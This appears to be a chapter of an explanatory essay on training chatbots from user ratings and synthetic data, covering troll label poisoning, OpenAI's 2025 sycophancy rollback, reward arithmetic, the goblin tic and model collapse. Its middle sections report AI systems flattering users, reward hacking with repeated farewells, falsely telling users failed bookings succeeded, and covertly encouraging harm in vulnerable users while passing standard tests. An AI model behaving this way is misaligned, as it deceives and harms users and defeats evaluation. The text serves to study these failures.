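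Hostile users' ratings were not necessarily dishonest. Even in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the chatbot's messages that users had liked, compared with 77% of those that users had not rated. But likes from users in general were only weak evidence that a message was good. Across all conversations, crowdworkers judged 83% of the chatbot's messages good, and 90% of the liked ones. A like therefore raised the odds that a message was good from about 4.9 to 1 to about 8.7 to 1, which is less than double, while the "reasonably good judge" in the earlier arithmetic multiplied the odds by 4.5. Dislikes were also unreliable, since crowdworkers approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical.

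### Finding users who give false labels

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested how much dishonest users could damage a safety filter trained on user labels. They simulated users who each supplied about ten messages and labelled them safe or unsafe. The messages came from crowdworkers and already had correct labels, so the researchers knew which labels were false. "Helpers" labelled everything correctly, while "trolls" reversed 80% of their labels. When all the users were helpers, the filter was wrong 4% of the time. When half were trolls, 40% of the labels were false and the error rate rose to 31%.

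To look for false labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the labels of the rest, and compared its predictions with what users had said. A single disagreement is ambiguous, since the model may be the one that is wrong. But trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so a user's other labels are informative. One method combined the two kinds of evidence:

score = α·f + (1 − α)·g

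Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label for this message, g is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and α sets their relative weight. Suppose a label is slightly more likely to be right than wrong (f = 0.6), but the user's other labels look bad (g = 0.2). With α at 0.5, the score is 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.5 would remove a message that would have passed on its own.

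| Method | Error, helpers only | Error, half trolls | Error, half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering of labels | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove the worst users, then suspicious messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the best method cut the error by more than half, but it raised it by one percentage point when all users were honest. Removing whole users worked less well by itself because it discarded the trolls' correct labels and kept the remaining users' mistakes.

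"Gaslight" trolls defeated all these methods. They wrote only subtly offensive messages, without obvious swear words, and labelled them all safe. The helpers had written no messages of that kind, so no correct labels contradicted the false ones. Filtering then made matters worse, because only 29% of the messages removed by the message-by-message method had false labels. The approach also depends on correct labels outnumbering false ones. If most labels were false, the model would presumably learn the trolls' labels and discard the helpers', much as the error estimates for NELL could not distinguish three good classifiers from three equally bad ones.

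The simulation was small, with about 200 training messages per run. Ju and colleagues also tried the combined score on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and it again did better than judging each message alone. But that test was about spotting poor or rude messages, so the evidence on false ratings is still mostly simulated. The researchers also did not study repeated rounds of learning, in which errors might compound.

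### Retraining on the public's conversations

Xu and colleagues retrained BlenderBot 3 on its public conversations. They first compared training methods on a small version, scoring its replies with a reward model, a classifier trained to predict whether people would call a message good. The reward model classified 83.3% of the original version's replies as good. Adding everything users had written to the training data lowered this to 79.0%, while adding all the chatbot's own messages raised it slightly, to 84.2%. The share rose to 90.4% when the researchers used the reward model to sort the chatbot's messages, then trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. This last figure is partly circular, because the same reward model sorted the training messages and scored the result. Overlap with replies written by experts, a more independent measure, rose only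 from 16.5 to 17.5 points out of 100.

The results for the full-sized model are more convincing. In a test that left out unsafe conversations, crowdworkers judged 85.3% of its replies good before retraining and 94.4% after three rounds. Members of the public also liked more of the new version's messages (3.5%, compared with 2.1% for the old version). Training on a chatbot's own replies had hurt performance in Hancock's experiments. It most likely helped here because most of BlenderBot 3's replies were already good, so lesson precision would be high even with a mediocre judge.

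The reward model's performance depended on who supplied its training ratings. Trained on some 94,000 ratings from the public, it agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages. Removing the ratings of suspect users raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 ratings from crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, since they also supplied the test answers. Still, finding more trustworthy raters helped far more than removing the least trustworthy ones. A system open to everyone needs to give its sources different weights rather than count each message or rating equally.

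### Whether filtering the output is enough

One could object that this weighing is unnecessary if a filter blocks every bad reply before a user sees it. That is largely right for the well-established part of Tay's failure, the repeat command, which needed a filter or, better, removal. More careful training would not have helped. BuzzFeed News reports that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but they were clearly not enough.

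BlenderBot 3 had much stronger protection. A trained safety classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Crowdworkers found only about 1% of its messages inappropriate. Yet the classifier scored 51 out of 100 on labelled messages from the public website, against 80 to 94 on standard test sets. The comparison is harsh, because the unsafe replies that reached users were ones the classifier had missed. After the team retrained it on labelled messages from the website, it scored 98. So the filter also had to learn from use, and somebody had to decide whose labels to trust. If the public had supplied the labels, trolls could have corrupted the filter, an attack that Ju and colleagues simulated.

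A safety filter also doesn't catch replies that are harmless but wrong. BlenderBot 3 was off topic or made no sense far more often than it was rude. Its drop to 79.0% after training on users' messages was a drop in general quality, which blocking bad output can't restore.

Tay and BlenderBot 3 are now outdated, and the public assistants of 2026 are far more capable. Anthropic's current policy, described earlier, lets it use some chats and feedback to train later models, so it has time to filter that data before training on it. Filtering out data from untrustworthy users works best against people who misbehave repeatedly. It works much less well against honest people who approve of a pleasing but wrong answer, because nothing else they do looks suspicious.

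## The ChatGPT update that learned flattery from user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that praised and agreed with users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear when a franker answer would serve them better. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks those ratings contributed to the problem. These users were mostly marking the answers they liked, unlike Tay's attackers, who wanted it to fail.

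### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o, its main model at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

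The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately and then merges them into one model. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change made thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings an extra reward in training. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of shaping its models, so it isn't clear how new the practice was. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the ratings, which would be the best evidence of how much they mattered.

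### How reward signals combine

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software gives each answer a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's reward draws on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine a main signal with ratings is a weighted average, where w is the share of the weight on ratings:

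total = (1 − w) × main + w × ratings

Suppose an honest answer to a user's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.5 on user ratings because it points out a flaw. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on ratings.

| Weight on ratings (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

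The honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so they tie when w is one third, and the flattering answer wins when w is higher. The honest answer always leads by 0.2 on the main signal, but that lead counts for less as w grows. Developers can't avoid this by keeping the main signal's weight at 1 and adding ratings on top. Training compares answers with one another, so only the ratio of the weights matters, and weights of 1 and 0.5 rank the answers the same way as weights of two thirds and one third.

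With the same numbers, two changes that are each harmless on their own can do harm together. Suppose ratings get a weight of 0.2, and so does another new signal that scores both answers as the ratings do. With either change alone, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. With both, the main signal's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI's case was more complicated, since memory and fresher data are not rewards, but testing each change separately would miss the problem in much the same way.

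A narrow win can have a large effect. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, then

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the flattering answer's lead in total reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that starts out flattering one user in ten, with β at 0.05. When ratings carry a weight of 0.2, d is −0.08 and flattery falls to about 2% of answers. When they carry 0.5, d is 0.1 and flattery rises to about 45%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of this process, in which a bias in people's comparisons of answers passes into the learned reward and training then amplifies it.

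### Why the checks passed

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts that covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were good. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used the product. Some experienced staff who had tried the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

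Accounts differ on how specific the staff's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its internal testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Management went ahead because users in the trial had come back more often. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the same investigation republished by another newspaper, also reports an early sign of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The April update may have worsened a problem that already existed.

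A larger trial would not have helped, because training had pushed the model towards answers that people approve of, and the trial measured that same approval. In the invented example, trial users would give the flattering model 0.9 and the honest one 0.5, and more flattery would raise the score further. Such a trial can show that training failed to please people, but showing that pleasing them did them no good requires a measure that doesn't depend on their approval, such as whether the answer was correct.

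Meta's results show how reassuring this kind of agreement can look. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave, but the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to help decide on releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

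### What training for approval does

Han and colleagues also used the score as a reward, in the most direct published test on real users. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, scored by a model trained on expert judgments, and 0.3 to safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each signal had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined each signal's share of the training rather than how scores were combined for a single answer. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users.

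| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed at 0.7. Han and colleagues explain that a training run can change the model only by a fixed amount, so the more it changes the model to earn hearts, the less it can do for the other goals. Safety scores also fell. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% rise means only about 280 more hearts per million messages.

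The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what its designers wanted. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. In the invented example, if an answer needed at least 0.7 on the main signal to earn credit for ratings, the flattering answer could not win, however much weight ratings were given.

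An earlier simulation produced much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small model by Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and travel bookings. Some of the simulated therapy users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and within a few rounds the model gave it. The booking users could not see that the booking tool had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had worked. A polite user who thanks an assistant for failed work also rewards it for falsely claiming success.

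A model can learn harmful behaviour even when only a few users reward it. Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy conversations by making only 2% of the users gullible or overdependent. The model learned to recognise these users from the background information it received, and encouraged their harmful plans while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training set, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. In the booking task, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the trained model from making false claims about bookings, but it learned to persuade users not to book instead.

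The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the results don't measure how often real users would reward them. The results still show that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently, and this will barely change an average over all users. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

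### How people rate flattery

The invented example assumed a large gap in ratings between honest and flattering answers. Measured gaps are smaller, and depend on what the flattering answer is compared with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. Some read a chatbot's answer about an invented quarrel, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated answers that took their side 9% higher in quality, and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. They were also 28% less willing to apologise or make amends in the invented quarrels, and 10% less willing in the real ones.

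This is fairly strong evidence that users' approval can rise as the benefit to them falls. But in the live comparison, the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, rather than to give balanced advice. Few people would enjoy that treatment. Nobody could establish who had been in the wrong in the real conflicts, either.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two were told to be sycophantic, and an "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits but stay respectful. On factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. But when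 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions, they trusted the objective one less than the ordinary one and were less satisfied with it, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average against 4.41. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so the ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. They may also have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

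The sycophantic versions did no better with users than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found something similar with 1,500 people who made economic decisions with or without a chatbot's advice. People found a more sycophantic version of the chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a rating scale) and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Approval seems to rise as a model becomes more agreeable, then level off at about the point ordinary models have already reached. If so, ratings would discourage a developer from making its model franker but give it little reason to add flattery.

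Conlon and Schwardmann's results also complicate the claim that flattery harms people. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but its advice still drew people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also made them somewhat more accurate on problems with a right answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the convergence almost disappeared. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected sycophantic advice to push people further apart. Mildly slanted advice can evidently still contain useful information, although this may be less true for personal quarrels than for investment decisions.

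### OpenAI's remedies and current models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when a user trial looks good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and fuller release notes. These steps address the failure well, especially the commitment to act on testers' doubts. The shorter account also promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is less convincing, because the flattering version reportedly won its trial when people came back more often, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also wanted to return to the chatbot that took their side.

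OpenAI went further with GPT-5 in August 2025, grading answers for sycophancy and using the grades as a training reward to discourage flattery, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Because the model was trained with the same kind of grade, some of this improvement may be specific to OpenAI's way of grading. Still, the company was now measuring sycophancy directly instead of users' approval.

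Later measurements are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. Naveed and Fain's ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on questions where 50% would be neutral. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because blatant flattery may have become rarer while a milder slant remained. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that sycophancy differed between chat apps and the direct access that developers use. Tests through developer access, which made up most of Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, may therefore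 misjudge what people see in an app.

### What ratings are good for

OpenAI still defends ratings as a signal, saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Han and colleagues' data on new users of Meta AI offer some support. When the share of thumbs-down in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. Users also know what they were trying to do, while a paid annotator has to guess. That may partly explain why crowdworkers approved so many of the BlenderBot 3 messages that users had marked as nonsensical. OpenAI was also watching user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it recognised its mistake.

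A thumbs-down points to a fault the user noticed, but users can also give a thumbs-up to an answer whose faults they missed. Developers could therefore investigate dislikes as fault reports and count likes only for answers that have passed some other check. They can also look at what users do with an answer, as Cursor does when it rewards its coding models according to users' actions in the editor. This may reward flattery less, because a programmer who enjoys a compliment about the code still has to decide whether to keep the edit.

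## Models trained on the output of earlier models

In April 2026 OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins for months. A reward used in training had given its models a habit the company did not intend, as users' ratings had a year earlier, but this time later models may also have learned the habit from text that earlier models wrote. Many developers now train new models partly on such text, called synthetic data, and the text they collect from the web contains more of it whether they want it or not. Some researchers have warned that models trained this way will get steadily worse, while others have found conditions in which synthetic data improves them.

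### The goblin investigation

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check for those words too. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

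With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures increased again. A second investigation found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains part of the gap, since a model told to be playful will probably use odder metaphors, but it doesn't explain why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

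OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been near 50%. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward, so it is hard to say how much the reward favored those words.

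This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In invented figures, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in others.

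### From the reward to the next model

OpenAI also describes a slower route, through the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate a selected set of examples. If the rewarded answers contain the word "goblin", the examples will too, and a model trained on them will use the word more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

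GPT-5.5 still had the habit because it had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Yet GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Retiring a setting removes a prompt but doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

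Some links in this chain have much better evidence than others:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favours creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | Measured |
| The words become more common under the Nerdy prompt | Mention rates during training | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| The habit transfers to answers without the prompt | Nearly the same proportional rise | Rise measured, transfer inferred |
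| Rewarded answers carry the words into fine-tuning data | Many examples in GPT-5.5's data | Presence measured, origin inferred |
| The fine-tuning data strengthens the habit in the next model | More creature words in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 | Rise measured, cause inferred |

The evidence that the habit transferred between settings is quite convincing, because the rates in both rose together during training even though the reward applied to only one. The evidence that GPT-5.5 learned the habit from the examples is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report fine-tuning the same model with and without the creature words, which would test this. GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit from the reward during its own training, from the examples, or from both. OpenAI is suitably cautious, saying that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic.

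*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that even a faint preference in a reward is enough to influence the model trained on it. The researchers trained models on scores from judges with a built-in preference, such as for one animal over another. They split the reward into a part shared by two judges with opposite preferences and a part on which the judges differed. The second part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the preference from passing to the model in both setups where they tested this. In another setup, though, the effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the sentence that gave the judge its preference.

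### How variety shrinks without any reward

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. Rare cases disappear from the output first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety. This happens even though nothing favours one kind of output over another, whereas mentions of goblins increased because a reward favoured them.

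Rare cases can disappear by chance during sampling. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does and the next model trains only on those texts, it can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained the same way.

Something similar happens to quantities that vary smoothly, and a bell curve shows it exactly. Take a curve with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw n numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its mean is the sample's average, m, and its variance is

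s² = (1/n) × Σ(x − m)²

This is too small on average, because m comes from the same sample and therefore sits closer to it than the true mean does. The shortfall follows from an identity:

Σ(x − μ)² = Σ(x − m)² + n(m − μ)²

The left side is nσ² on average. An average of n numbers has variance σ²/n, so the last term is σ² on average. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the sum around m, and dividing by n gives

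expected s² = σ² × (n − 1)/n

The next generation starts from the shrunken curve and shrinks it again, so after k generations the expected variance is ((n − 1)/n)^k of the original. With n = 100 and k = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. The average is higher because a few runs happen to stay wide.

Dividing by n underestimates the variance on average, so statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead. The expected variance then stays constant across generations, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of any single run still goes to zero with probability 1. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations. The average stays at 100% only because the variance grows very large in a few runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process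 as a random walk and finds that biased estimates, such as those from dividing by n, speed up collapse.

The centre of the curve also drifts. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 runs with 100 samples per generation. The spread tended to zero in every run, but around a different value each time. The models in such a chain therefore come to put nearly all their probability on a narrow range of values, and chance partly determines where that range lies.

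### How long collapse takes

The pace of collapse depends heavily on the number of samples per generation, and a hundred is very few. With a million, the same formula gives an expected variance after 100 generations that is still 99.99% of the original. Suresh and colleagues proved that the number of generations a bell curve takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation.

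Similarly, they found that how long a word survives depends on how often it appeared in the original corpus. By their bounds, a word that appeared 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of lasting 100 generations, while a word that appeared once has about a 1% to 3% chance. Corpus size is therefore the wrong measure of the danger to a rare subject, since a corpus of trillions of words may contain only a handful of pages about a minor language or an uncommon disease.

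These results assume that each model learns the frequencies in its data as well as the data allow, which real neural networks don't do. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be unable to represent the true pattern, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may miss the best fit. Either error could make collapse faster or slower.

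### The 2024 experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters and was small even by 2024 standards. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial collection of the same size, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They continued this way for nine generations.

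"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measures how well language models predict real Wikipedia text after training on the output of earlier models. It uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

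The text also got visibly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models lost variety and mostly wrote text to which the first model would have given a high probability. They also picked up new errors, writing some text that the first model would almost never have produced.

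The decline was probably faster than it had to be because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability. This removes rare wordings at every generation, in addition to any lost by chance. Repetition was another plausible cause, but penalising it made the models worse.

### Keeping the original data

The experiment that drew the most attention discarded all the original data after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this approach with one that adds each new batch of generated text to all the earlier data. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, starting from a fresh model each time. The loss on test stories rose from generation to generation when new stories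 replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

Accumulating data also makes the dataset bigger, which might have explained the result on its own. To check, the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of generated ones. The models still got worse, although more slowly, so both the older data and the quantity mattered.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose each generation fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data, then generates new data from the line with some random noise. Let C be the first model's expected error. After k generations the expected errors are

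replacing: C × k

accumulating: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

Under replacement, each generation's noise adds the same amount, C, to the error. Under accumulation, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the fitted line only 1/i as far. Because the error is a squared quantity, that noise adds only C/i². The total never exceeds π²/6 times C, or about 1.645C, however many generations there are. After 100 generations, the error is 100C under replacement and about 1.63C under accumulation, even though only 1% of the accumulated data is original.

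An error that stays bounded can still grow. The limit in this example is 64% above the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism, noting that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly despite accumulation. Major differences such as gender survived, but glasses and accessories seemed to vanish, so the average result can look acceptable while rare details disappear.

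### Which account fits real training

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Researchers sometimes disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Researchers who counted any increase in error as collapse saw collapse in this result, while those who required the error to grow without limit took it as evidence against collapse.

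Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection to the alarming results is that developers don't discard their old data after training a model. They keep it, add new human writing, and filter both. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare data, and that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-led the work on accumulation, so this assessment isn't independent, but it is hard to dispute that developers keep old data. Accumulation isn't an exact description of what they do either, because a developer with a limited budget trains on only a selection from the growing pool. For that case, Schaeffer and colleagues know of experiments in which the error seems to stabilise, but of no proof that it must.

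Since then, larger experiments have tested how much synthetic text affects a single generation of models. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web text and two kinds of synthetic text. A model produced the first kind by rewriting web pages in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and the second by writing textbook chapters from little more than keywords.

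Web pages rewritten by a model caused no degradation. Given enough data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on model-written textbooks worked notably worse than training on web text, a pattern Kang and colleagues consider consistent with collapse. Mixing one third textbooks into the web text eventually helped, but two thirds hurt. The difference between rewritten pages and textbooks is probably due to variety, since a rewritten page keeps the subject and many details of the original, whereas a textbook chapter depends mainly on what the model tends to write. Pages rewritten by a model with 70 billion parameters were no more useful than those rewritten by one with 8 billion.

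*It's All Training* (2026) went further by using no ordinary web text. Researchers at the AI company PleIAs and several universities had models write nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, based mostly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They trained a model of about 600 million parameters on this synthetic text and two models of the same design on other text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had received extra training in answering questions.

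The project also ran into the loss of variety that collapse theory predicts. When the researchers prompted one large model with changing instructions, its questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats. They got around this by choosing the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of user and other features at random, and by training a separate model to follow those choices. A fifth of the examples called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the model being trained would not learn that every question has a confident answer. That model's knowledge was still limited by its sources, and it did much worse than a comparable model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

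The theoretical paper *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers a network of models that learn from one another. In this network, a model collapses if its training data can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a model with no stable source of information. A model trained entirely on another's output can avoid collapse if the other has a stable source. By this account, the source of synthetic text matters more than its share of the corpus.

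This evidence favours the accumulation account for average quality and suggests that the 2024 experiment is a poor forecast for large models whose developers keep their data. But Kang and colleagues and the PleIAs project each tested only one generation. None of these studies followed a chain of large models over many rounds of mixed and filtered data, and even if one had, average scores would be a poor way to detect the loss of rare cases.

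### Synthetic data that passes an external check

Under both replacement and accumulation, nobody checks the generated data before using it. A developer can instead keep only the output that passes a test. Software can recompute a mathematical answer, check every step of a formal proof, or run generated code. The test adds information the model lacked about which of its attempts were right.

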